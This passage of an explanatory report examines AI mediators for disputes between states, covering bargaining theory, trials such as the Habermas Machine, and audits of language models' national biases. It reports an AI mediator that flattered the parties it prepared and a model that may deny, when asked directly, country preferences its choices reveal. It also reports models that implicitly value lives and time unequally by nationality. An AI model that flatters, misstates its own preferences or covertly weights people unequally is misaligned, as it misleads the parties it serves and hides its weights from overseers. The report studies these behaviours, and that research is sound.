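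A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both states name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. The seller whose value is $50 million does best to ask for $58.3 million, and the buyer whose value is $70 million does best to offer $55 million. Because the offer is below the asking price, they miss a deal worth $20 million.

### An AI that hears both sides in confidence

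If both states trusted an AI, each could tell it what the water right was really worth to them, and the AI could keep the figures secret. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already covers this arrangement. Under the revelation principle, a broker who takes confidential reports and gives both sides a reason to be honest could produce any result that the two could reach by bargaining. The theorem limits what any such broker can achieve, however intelligent it is.

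To reach the limit, an AI that heard $50 million from the seller and $70 million from the buyer would have to announce that there was no deal, although it knew that both would be happy with $60 million. Proposing that price would help these two states. But if states expected the AI to rescue deals in this way, they would have less to lose by misstating their values, and they would stop reporting them honestly. Human mediators, whose reputations depend on signed agreements, would find it hard to keep a promise not to rescue deals. An AI might keep it more reliably if its developers designed it to and the states could check that they had.

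A trusted AI can do more by changing the conditions the theorem assumes. The states' secrets matter less if the AI can check reservoir levels, crop yields and construction costs for itself. If it can establish that the right is worth less than $40 million to the seller and more than $60 million to the buyer, the ranges no longer overlap, and both states gain from a sale at $50 million. An outside donor can provide the missing money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, also show that two parties with secrets can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

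The AI can also change what the states are bargaining over. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the theorem to two different assets and found that the result depends on who owns them. If each state owns one asset and the two are worth more together, such as a reservoir and the power station below it, a procedure without subsidies can sometimes secure every worthwhile trade. If each state owns one of two wells, and a second well adds less than the first, no such procedure can. When one state owns both assets, efficient trade is possible only if they are worth less together than separately, partly because the owner may be better off without one of them, for instance if it is expensive to maintain. A mediator could use these results to decide which issues to combine in one package, since it can often find out who owns what and whether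 the assets are worth more together without asking either state for its secret figures.

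## What have experiments with AI mediators shown?

Researchers have tested AI mediators on strangers discussing public policy, people playing angry online sellers, and students preparing to argue with imaginary roommates. None of the participants represented a government, and most of the trials weighted everyone's interests equally, with little discussion of that choice. The trials are still relevant to states because they show how well an AI can find terms both sides accept, and which parts of the system determine whose interests count for more.

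### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the social theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, usually in groups of five. They considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members of a group didn't talk to one another. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and the machine looked for a statement that the whole group could endorse:

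1. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A smaller model, which had learned from earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the 16.
3. The system held a simulated election with these predicted rankings, and one statement won.
4. After several such elections, the members ranked the winners themselves and wrote criticisms of the statement that came top.
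5. The language model wrote new candidates that took the criticisms into account, and the elections started again.

The simulated elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time and counts how many rankings favour each. If the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method discards the narrowest ones until a winner emerges. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which matters when software can write ten versions of the same draft in a few seconds.

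To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These amateur mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus if the group liked their work. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead for the machine. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

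The process also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation had some effect beyond showing people what others thought.

### Where the weights go in

The machine's election counts each person's ranking once, but whoever runs the system could count some rankings several times without changing the rest of the process. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe this step as a "transparent lever" for controlling how the output represents different perspectives, and mention amplifying minorities as one possible use. A chatbot simply asked for a fair compromise has no such lever, and nobody can look up the weights it used.

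The choice of weights can decide the outcome, as it does for the three states that wanted a power plant, a canal and a flood barrier. With one vote each, every majority is 2 to 1, so the Schulze method produces a tie. With square-root votes (6, 4 and 3), the plant beats the canal by 9 to 4, the canal beats the barrier by 10 to 3, and the barrier beats the plant by 7 to 6. The method overrides the last result because it is the closest, and A gets its power plant. If A and C swapped weights, C would get its flood barrier. In a circle like this one, the state with the largest weight gets its whole ranking, even if its weight is only slightly larger than the others'.

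A predecessor of the Habermas Machine scored how much each person would like each statement. Its developers tried both adding up the scores with equal weights and considering only the most dissatisfied person. The 2026 paper points out that such methods depend on comparing scores between people and may reward those who exaggerate. Rankings avoid this comparison but leave out how much each party has at stake.

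Opinions can also gain or lose weight outside the election. In the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues estimated how far each side had pulled the group's statement towards its own position. To do this, they converted each opinion and statement into numbers and placed it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Each member of the minority then counted for about 1.4 times as much as each member of the majority, although everyone still had one vote.

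This is probably because the first statement suited the majority, so the minority had more to criticise and the revision answered its complaints. The majority doesn't seem to have minded much, since participants preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. Among states, though, revising in response to criticism could favour whoever complains most. A delegation with twenty lawyers can object to every clause, while a three-person mission may object to only one. To weight states equally, an operator would therefore have to measure each state's influence on the text as well as give each state one vote.

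### When the AI guesses some parties better than others

A simulated election is fair only if the system predicts everyone's ranking equally well. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who normally write in non-standard English or another language.

Poor predictions of a state's preferences reduce its weight. Suppose the system has to guess which of two drafts each state prefers. If it is right about one state 90% of the time, it casts that state's vote against its wishes the other 10%, so the state has 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of a vote on average. If it is right about another state only 70% of the time, that state has 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a vote. The second state has half as much influence as the first, even though the rule officially treats them alike.

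One remedy in the paper is to show people their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes. Another is to have the system ask when it is unsure. Both would be practical with governments because there are few of them, but a government could also claim that an accurate prediction was wrong. According to the paper, the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use.

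Good predictions also need suitable data. The machine's small prediction model did better than a much larger general-purpose one, mainly because it had been trained on people's rankings of statements like those it had to judge. Governments seldom publish rankings of draft treaties, so a developer would have far less of this data to train on.

The first step, generating candidate statements, matters as well, because even a perfectly fair election among sixteen drafts won't help a state much if all of them suit its neighbour. The original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure that the drafts represented a range of views.

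### Disputes with something to lose

People give up nothing by agreeing on a statement about the voting age. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied a more hostile situation, in which a customer says an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller says the customer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. In the experiment, 164 people in the United States played the seller, and an AI always played the buyer. Each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies to show what mattered most. The buyer's points were fixed in advance, and the mediator could see both sides' points.

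| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58.0% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The mediators' messages differed much more clearly. The AI suggested a trade-off in 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans, although the humans intervened almost as often. For example, the AI might propose a full refund in exchange for the jersey, with both sides updating their reviews, while one human told the parties that both would have to make some compromises.

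When the two sides cared about different things, sellers got significantly more of what they wanted with the AI than with a human mediator. The AI's advantage for both sides combined fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human mediators were paid volunteers with a page of instructions, so the trial doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional.

Suggesting trades is the part of mediation that depends least on weights. If both states prefer one draft to another, that draft ranks higher whatever weights the mediator gives them. The weights start to matter when the mediator can help one state only at the other's expense. The experiment's measure of joint success also involved a choice of weights, because it added the seller's points to the buyer's as if a point meant the same to both.

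### Preparing each side alone

Human mediators often speak to each party separately before the talks. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built an AI system for these conversations and compared it with professional mediators. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two roommates about chores, noise and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes with the AI, and the other 18 spent the same time with a human mediator.

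Both groups became more trusting of their mediator and more confident of a good outcome. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the human mediators. But it agreed with the students too readily: about 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. On a five-point scale, students rated the disputed issues an average of 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI than before, and 0.36 points less important after talking to a human.

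These groups are too small to establish that flattery hardened anyone's position, but an AI that privately assures every delegation that its demands are reasonable may make them all less willing to settle. If the mediator then decides who should concede more based on how much importance each party attaches to an issue, the flattery also affects the weights it gives their interests.

Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions so that the AI would challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. With 22 more students, its affirmation rate fell to 17%. The students' confidence in negotiating still rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator did not. None of the students in either study went on to negotiate, so neither shows whether the preparation led to better agreements.

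### When AI plays every part

Talks with many parties are expensive to stage with people, so some researchers have simulated all the participants. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six teaching exercises from Harvard Law School, each with several parties and issues. One language model played the parties, and another acted as the mediator and scored how far the parties agreed. A basic mediator had simple instructions about when and how to speak. A more elaborate one first looked for misunderstandings, anger and faulty reasoning, then chose a strategy to deal with them. The table shows the average rise in agreement during the talks, in percentage points, over 30 conversations.

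| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic mediator | Elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The elaborate mediator helped most, in relative terms, when the parties were competing. When the parties put off difficult topics and settled the easy ones first, both mediators produced worse results than having no mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is forming. Diplomats often leave the hardest issue until last, so an AI that keeps bringing it up could do damage.

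The agreement score is a way of weighting the parties, because it averages over every pair of them. A draft that pleases only four of five states increases agreement in six of the ten pairs, so training a mediator to raise this score might produce one that neglects the interests of whichever state is hardest to satisfy.

A later test used harder cases, including international ones. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, developed 40 scenarios from real disputes in eight fields and kept only those that simulated parties had failed to resolve in three attempts without help. The mediator had to infer each party's priorities from the conversation. The best of eight leading models closed about a third of the gap between the agreement the parties reached alone and full agreement. For instance, parties who would have reached 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 without a mediator would reach 0.6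 with one. Performance varied sharply with the parties' emotions, culture and negotiating style. Simulated parties are a weak substitute for governments, however, because they face no pressure from voters or an army.

### Advice on Syria, Sudan and Mexico

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), an organisation that works on conflicts and political transitions, tested AI on problems from its own fieldwork. In July 2025, *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) reported how ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral responded to three requests for advice, one each from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two five-person teams of IFIT researchers scored the answers on ten dimensions, such as whether the model asked basic questions and disclosed the risks of its advice.

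Scorers for IFIT's *AI on the Frontline* (2025) did not know which model had written which answer. According to the study's dataset, a "strong yes" on a dimension earned 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5. The pass mark was 50, equivalent to a "yes" on all ten dimensions. The average score was 26.7, and the best model, Gemini, scored 37.8.

IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same six systems and the same scenarios. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1. ChatGPT came first with 47.0, and Gemini was the only system whose score fell. No system passed in either year. The announcement doesn't say who scored the second round.

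The scores reflect IFIT's own idea of good practice, and all the answers in the 2025 test came from AI, so there is no human score to compare them with. The 2025 test also used free versions of the models. Their default behaviour seems to be part of the problem. *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (IFIT, 2025) reported that a few extra sentences of instructions could reduce the main weaknesses IFIT had found, although IFIT still considered the models unreliable. Advising one person is also different from mediating, so the results are most relevant to a government or local peacemaker who consults a chatbot alone and may get a confident plan from a system that hasn't asked who else is involved.

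### Two sides of unequal size

From April to July 2024, more than 100 civil society peacebuilders from opposite sides of the war between Israelis and Palestinians used AI to look for common ground. The organisers expected unequal numbers from the two sides. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues and then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on other people's, a language model combined the most widely accepted ideas into clearer texts, and human experts reviewed these before a final vote.

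The organisers didn't want to turn people away to make the groups equal, so they mainly ranked statements by their support in the group that liked them least. Imagine 100 people on one side and 25 on the other:

| | Support among the 100 | Support among the 25 | Overall support | Lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 40% | 84% | 40% |
| Statement 2 | 75% | 80% | 76% | 75% |

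Statement 2 comes first under the organisers' rule, but statement 1 would if every person counted equally. The rule counts people within each group but gives the groups equal weight, whatever their size. This makes sense for a joint declaration, which is worth little unless both sides support it. The rule would be harder to defend for dividing a river's water, because a small group could block every division except the one it preferred.

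Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. Palestinian citizens of Israel had a group of their own, so a statement they disliked would rank low even if everyone else approved. Splitting the participants further by age or religion would have given each subgroup the same power. Konya and colleagues therefore added a second ranking method, so that a statement with support across the main divide could still rank high if it seemed unpopular with one subgroup.

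The process produced ten joint statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region, and at least 84% of the participants on every side supported each one. This is impressive for those months, but the participants were peacebuilders, who were probably more willing to agree than most of their compatriots. The project also had no comparison group, and Konya works for Remesh, the company whose software it used.

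### From individuals to states

An AI mediator for states could more safely borrow these trials' procedures than rely on their results. Writing many drafts, inviting criticism and looking for trades should work as well for a treaty as for a refund dispute. But in most of the trials, each party was one person who knew what they wanted and could tell the AI. A delegation that ranks drafts gives its government's view, and the AI can't check that view with everyone the government represents, which in India's case is 1.48 billion people.

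Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose a method for large numbers of people. A thousand residents would form 100 groups of ten. The AI would find a statement for each group, then combine those statements in two further rounds. If the groups were countries, this would be a form of two-tier voting, and India's statement would count as much as Tuvalu's unless someone gave it more weight.

The stakes were also much lower than in diplomacy. A seller in the jersey experiment could earn only an extra $3, so sellers had little reason to deceive the mediator. Participants could change their minds in an hour without anyone's permission, whereas a diplomat persuaded by the other side would still have to convince a ministry at home. Even so, when 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the Habermas Machine, their views shifted on several subjects, such as prisons and asylum, but not on Brexit.

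The Bonn trial involved real climate negotiators, but they weren't settling a dispute. Tessler and colleagues mention negotiations between states over international regulations only as a speculative use. They add that the parties would have to agree beforehand to use AI, and that it might handle only the first phase, leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to existing negotiation methods.

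## Which countries do today's language models favour when left to themselves?

Unlike the Habermas Machine, an ordinary chatbot has no weights that a mediator can look up, but its choices imply weights it acquired in training. Researchers have tried to measure these since 2025, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. One model ranked lives saved in Nigeria far above lives saved in the United States, while others priced an hour of a European's time well above an hour of an African's.

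### How choices reveal weights

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because they didn't always give the same answer, the researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and counted how often each outcome won. They then gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, choosing the numbers that best fitted this formula:

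P(x beats y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If two outcomes each have a spread of 1 and their average utilities are 1.15 apart, the model should pick the better one about 79% of the time.

For lives, the researchers also varied N, the number of people saved in each country, and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

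An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in another. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, and saving one Japanese person has 1.15 more utility than saving one American. Saving *N* Americans has the same utility as saving one Japanese person when 0.5 × ln(*N*) = 1.15, so the exchange rate is about 10 Americans to one Japanese person.

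This method can make a modest preference look enormous, so the direction of an exchange rate is more informative than its size. If the model's choices depended less on the number of people, so that a was 0.25, the same gap of 1.15 would give a rate of about 100 to 1, but the model would still choose one Japanese person over one American only 79% of the time.

The larger models were fairly consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a single ranking describes their choices quite well. That consistency would make it reasonable to speak of a model having weights for states' interests at all.

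### Lives in different countries

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, cites the model's full ranking, from most to least valued: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. The model valued one Nigerian life as much as about 20 American lives.

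A mediating AI that applied such weights would favour almost any draft that moved a risk from Nigeria to the United States. The weights are broadly higher for poorer countries, but poverty doesn't justify valuing a life in Nigeria more than one in the United States. It is a reason to value an extra dollar more in Nigeria.

The wording of the question may explain part of the result. The prompt said that the options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asked models which implied state they would prefer. A model might take news that a Nigerian has survived a terminal disease as a sign that good hospitals are reaching more people, but infer very little from the same news about an American. It could then prefer the first news without caring more about the Nigerian. In a rerun with a reworded question, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities.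 When researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral option, it consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality.

This weakens the claim that GPT-4o placed a stable value on a Nigerian or an American. It is less reassuring for mediation, where an AI often can't choose a neutral option. If it has to choose three of forty drafts to show the negotiators, the drafts it picks will include losses for some people.

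Some of the newer models that have replaced GPT-4o show similar patterns. Aigazine's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Sparks Ethical Concerns Over Unequal Moral Weighting Across Countries* reports secondhand that Arctotherium's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the value of Nigerian lives at 10.8 times that of British ones. Unequal rates are not inevitable, since Grok 4 Fast was roughly even-handed about race and sex, though it was the only model in Arctotherium's late 2025 rerun that was. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the original researchers work, now runs a dashboard that applies the method to countries, testing GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok and DeepSeek.

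### The same model in a different job

The same model may draft a treaty and write the press release about it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences stay the same across such different tasks. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model faced the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The models could reason for a few hundred words before answering, which most earlier tests did not allow.

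In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture and which is more democratic. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between two settings. For the larger Llama model, rewording the question had a significant effect in only 10% of cases, and changing the randomness of its answers did so in 5%.

An earlier audit found that GPT-4o mini favoured the Global North, meaning the richer countries of Europe and North America and a few others such as Australia and Japan. On subjective questions, Trhlik and colleagues found that the French model Mistral, the Chinese model Qwen and the American model Claude all leaned towards the Global South. All five models they tested moved further towards the South when writing a video script, and towards the North when they had no task. Most audits give the model no task,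 so they probably make models look more favourable to the Global North than they are in use.

The second experiment repeated the utility test with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions. The overall ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, because every model puts preventing nuclear war far above receiving a dollar. The ratio of one outcome's utility to another's varied much more across the five settings. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. In the school essay setting, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions, but it did so for none of them in the news article, Reddit post or no-task settings.

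None of these settings was a mediation, so the results don't directly measure how a mediating AI would weigh states' interests. The language of the prompt may also matter, since delegations often work in several languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the political leanings of five models, and between 40% and 50% of the pairwise rankings reversed when the prompt was no longer in English. However, the study measured ideology rather than favouritism towards countries, and some of the models had such similar scores that chance could have reversed their order.

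### Four models in the General Assembly

Resolutions that governments have actually voted on are a less artificial test than choices between lives. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the full texts of 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted non-unanimously between 1946 and 2025. The prompt told the models to support, oppose or abstain on each resolution, considering only its content and not assuming that they represented any country.

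Chupilkin placed models and states on one scale using a method political scientists developed for governments. It gives each voter a position, called an ideal point, on a line, and finds the positions that best explain the votes. Resolutions that clearly divide states into camps affect the result more than those nearly all states support. Researchers usually interpret the positions as measuring support for the US-led international order. One unit on the line is the standard deviation of all the positions.

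| Model | Supported, all resolutions | Supported, where the US voted no and China and Russia yes | Nearest permanent member, 2001–2025 | Distance from the US, 2001–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia, 0.248 | 2.411 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia, 0.144 | 2.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia, 0.182 | 2.005 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 37.8% | 36.1% | France, 0.408 | 1.459 |

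All four models, including the three American ones, were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. The Chinese model was closest to France. A delegation evidently can't predict much about how a model will vote from where its company is based.

GPT-5 supported nearly every resolution, and its support barely fell on the 2,104 that the United States opposed and both China and Russia favoured. DeepSeek's support was much lower overall, but it hardly changed on these resolutions either. Both models seem to have had a general tendency to vote yes or no. Any voter that usually votes yes will have a record far from that of the United States, so GPT-5's votes don't show that it sides with Russia. Claude's support fell by about 13 percentage points on these resolutions, mostly because it abstained more.

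The resolutions are also worded in ways that are easy to agree with. One on the right to food calls hunger an outrage and passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. All four models supported it. A government votes on the whole text, including clauses on trade, technology transfer and finance that may create obligations for it, while a model that answers in one word can endorse the principle without taking on any obligation. The sample includes only resolutions that passed, so high support isn't unusual in itself. Mexico supported 92.6% of those it voted on and India 82.6%.

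The results also depend on the measure. A simpler score averages across votes, counting 1 when two voters agree, 0.75 when only one abstains, and 0 when they take opposite sides. On that score, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were closest to China. But China supported 84.8% of the resolutions it voted on, so a program that always answered "support" would have agreed with it 84.8% of the time. DeepSeek's lowest score was with China.

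*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a different test of UN votes, with different results. Gemini's odds of matching a state's vote were 3.63 times DeepSeek's, with GPT and Qwen in between. When measured by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, every model except Gemini disagreed with China, and GPT disagreed most. The models' votes are therefore weak evidence that they favour any government, but they do show that several models readily endorse the language of adopted UN texts. A mediating AI with this habit might call a draft balanced because it reads like a UN resolution.

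### Four other models on the Security Council

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They used 722 Security Council records to test GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 22B and Qwen3-30B for bias towards or against the five permanent members. Overall, the models leaned against China and Russia and towards Britain, France and the United States.

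In one of the five tests, the model voted on 66 failed drafts as the representative of each country. Each vote scored 1 point if the model voted in favour and the country had voted against, −1 for the reverse, and half a point in either direction if only one of them abstained. A total above zero means the model was more supportive of the drafts than the country had been.

| Country played | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
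|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.0 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 21.3 | 19.8 | 13.2 |
| France | 17.2 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 13.5 |
| China | −30.0 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | 1.8 | −4.8 | 1.5 |

Only GPT-4o mini was strongly negative about China and Russia. The other three models portrayed China as more cooperative than its record, though to a lesser extent than the Western members. When the researchers repeated the test with ten elected members of the Council, such as Japan and Ghana, the models mostly overstated these countries' support slightly, and no such divide appeared.

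In two other tests the models compared the countries directly, for example by saying which of two was more "uncooperative" or who had contributed most to human rights. To check these answers, Choi and colleagues built a reference ranking from votes on the failed drafts. A vote in favour earned a country half a point, an abstention earned nothing and a vote against lost it a point, with adjustments for drafts that the country had helped to write. Compared with this ranking, China did worse in at least six of seven subject areas with every model, and the United States did better in at least six.

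The standard is doubtful. It ranks China first on human rights and the United States last, so a model that rated France's contribution above China's would count as biased against China. Votes on failed drafts show how often a country agreed to others' proposals, which is only a small part of what people mean by a contribution to human rights.

A fourth test told the models that one permanent member had vetoed a resolution, when in fact it had passed, and asked which member it was. Depending on the model, the answer was Russia in 37% to 89% of cases. GPT-4o mini most often named the United States, in about 60% of cases. The researchers count every such answer as bias, because nobody had voted against these resolutions. But if a model is told there was a veto and has to guess whose it was, naming a country that often uses its veto is sensible. In the last test, the models wrote headlines about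 failed drafts. The headlines were less favourable to Russia and more favourable to France, but the differences were tiny.

### How both results can be true

Chupilkin asked models for their own view of a text without mentioning any state's position. Choi and colleagues mostly asked what models thought of particular states, or how those states would vote. A model can agree with a state on most texts and still rate that state poorly. For example, it can support the right to food, as China and Russia did, and still rank both of them below Britain.

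The studies also tested different models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. Both come from the same company, but nobody has shown that they treat Russia similarly. One study measured distance from how the United States voted, while the other measured distance from how a model should have portrayed the United States.

A habit of saying yes might explain part of both findings. The United States often votes no in the General Assembly, so a model with this habit would often disagree with it when voting for itself, which would count as distance from Washington in one study. When the same model plays the United States, the habit would make the country look more supportive than it is, which would count as a bias in its favour in the other study. GPT-4o mini's scores for China and Russia don't fit this explanation, so at least that model probably has a specific bias.

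The two tendencies could cause trouble at different stages of a mediation. An AI might write drafts full of language that the United States habitually rejects, and then expect the United States to accept them. If the talks failed, the AI might be too quick to blame Russia.

### The price of an hour

In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a one-hour delay to an appointment in return for payments between $1 and $25. For each of the 193 UN members, they changed only the user's country and found the payment at which each model switched from no to yes. The table gives these payments, averaged over three wordings of the question. The last column shows the share of the variation between countries that average income explains.

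| Model | Africa | Europe | Explained by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

On average, the models valued an hour at $12.20 in Europe and $7.50 in Africa. Mistral's gap looks small partly because one wording led it to answer $25 for every country. Income doesn't fully explain the differences, since the models priced time lower in most Asian and South American countries than output per person would predict. DeepSeek and GLM did so in every South American country.

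Economists who use Negishi weights choose to count a dollar equally whoever has it. The models' valuations have a similar effect, though nobody chose it. Suppose a European and an African port could each shorten the other's queues by lengthening their own. GLM-5.2 on average values an hour of waiting at $6.30 for a European and $1.10 for an African, so an AI that used these averages would find it worthwhile to make five Africans wait an hour to save one European an hour. A delegation that saw only the total cost of each plan would have no reason to suspect this.

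He and colleagues don't say whether the gap is unfair. An hour's delay costs some people more money than others because wages differ. The cap at $25 may also have distorted some figures, and the payments were in dollars, which buy more in poorer countries. Still, the same kind of system that ranked Nigerian lives above American ones can put a low price on Nigerians' time, so it makes little sense to ask which countries a model favours without saying in what respect.

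### Guessing what a country wants

An AI with no preference between countries can still serve some of them badly because it knows less about them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine open models could predict answers to 160 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about matters such as family, religion and politics. The researchers gave each model a person's country and two other characteristics, such as age and income, and compared its predicted answers with those of real people who fit that description, covering 2,420 groups in 59 countries.

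Most models predicted people's answers more accurately for richer countries and for those where more people use the internet. They were relatively accurate for Australia, North America and Europe, and less so for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. More than 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, the answers it predicted for Iraqis were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis.

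When asked to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. Qwen2.5-72B, prompted in English, predicted that all Jordanians would choose freedom. In a simulated election, wrong predictions reduce a party's effective vote, and here they would reverse it. If the AI is right about only one Jordanian in ten, each Jordanian has 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 of a vote on average, so including more Jordanians would push the result further from what they want.

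When the researchers wrote the prompt in Arabic, the same model predicted that 79% would choose security, but prompts in local languages didn't help every model. Telling the model how similar people had answered related questions worked more reliably, roughly halving the unevenness between countries for GLM-4-9B. A mediator could do the same by giving the AI recent surveys from every country involved, if they exist. Jian and colleagues found that the most accurate model was not the most even across countries, and that the largest Qwen model was the least even of all. The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so their errors may be larger than those of current systems.

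Governments' positions are easier to find in print than their citizens' values, but models have trouble with these too. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, had models play members of the Security Council and predict their votes on drafts from 1994 to 2024. About 98% of the votes in the collection were in favour, so a model can look accurate by always predicting yes. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving equal importance to votes for, votes against and abstentions, and a guesser would score about 0.33. GPT-4o scored 0.68 in the detailed results. (The summary table gives 0.82, apparently because it swaps the figures for two tasks.)

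GPT-4o's score fell to 0.53 on votes after October 2023, when its training data ended. Its score on earlier votes was probably higher because the training data included some of those votes, or at least news coverage of them. The later score is a better guide to how it would do as a mediator, because mediators work on unresolved disputes. GPT-4o was also worse at predicting votes on drafts by Western countries (0.54) than on other drafts (0.69), so its accuracy on diplomacy doesn't simply favour the West.

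### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Choi and colleagues say a model can be called unbiased either because it describes each country accurately, even if reality is unequal, or because it treats all countries alike. They note that research on race and gender usually takes the second view, but they prefer the first for states. They argue that governments do behave differently and don't have the same moral claim to equal treatment as individuals.

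An AI's forecasts should be faithful to each state's record. If one state has rejected every draft that included a binding court, an AI that predicts it is as likely as its neighbours to sign another will waste everyone's time. But the record is a poor guide to how much a state's interests should count. A government that has blocked many agreements would look hard to satisfy, and an AI that let this affect the weights would reward it with better terms. Most of the interests at stake are also those of individuals, and a person whose house floods loses just as much if their government votes no at the UN.

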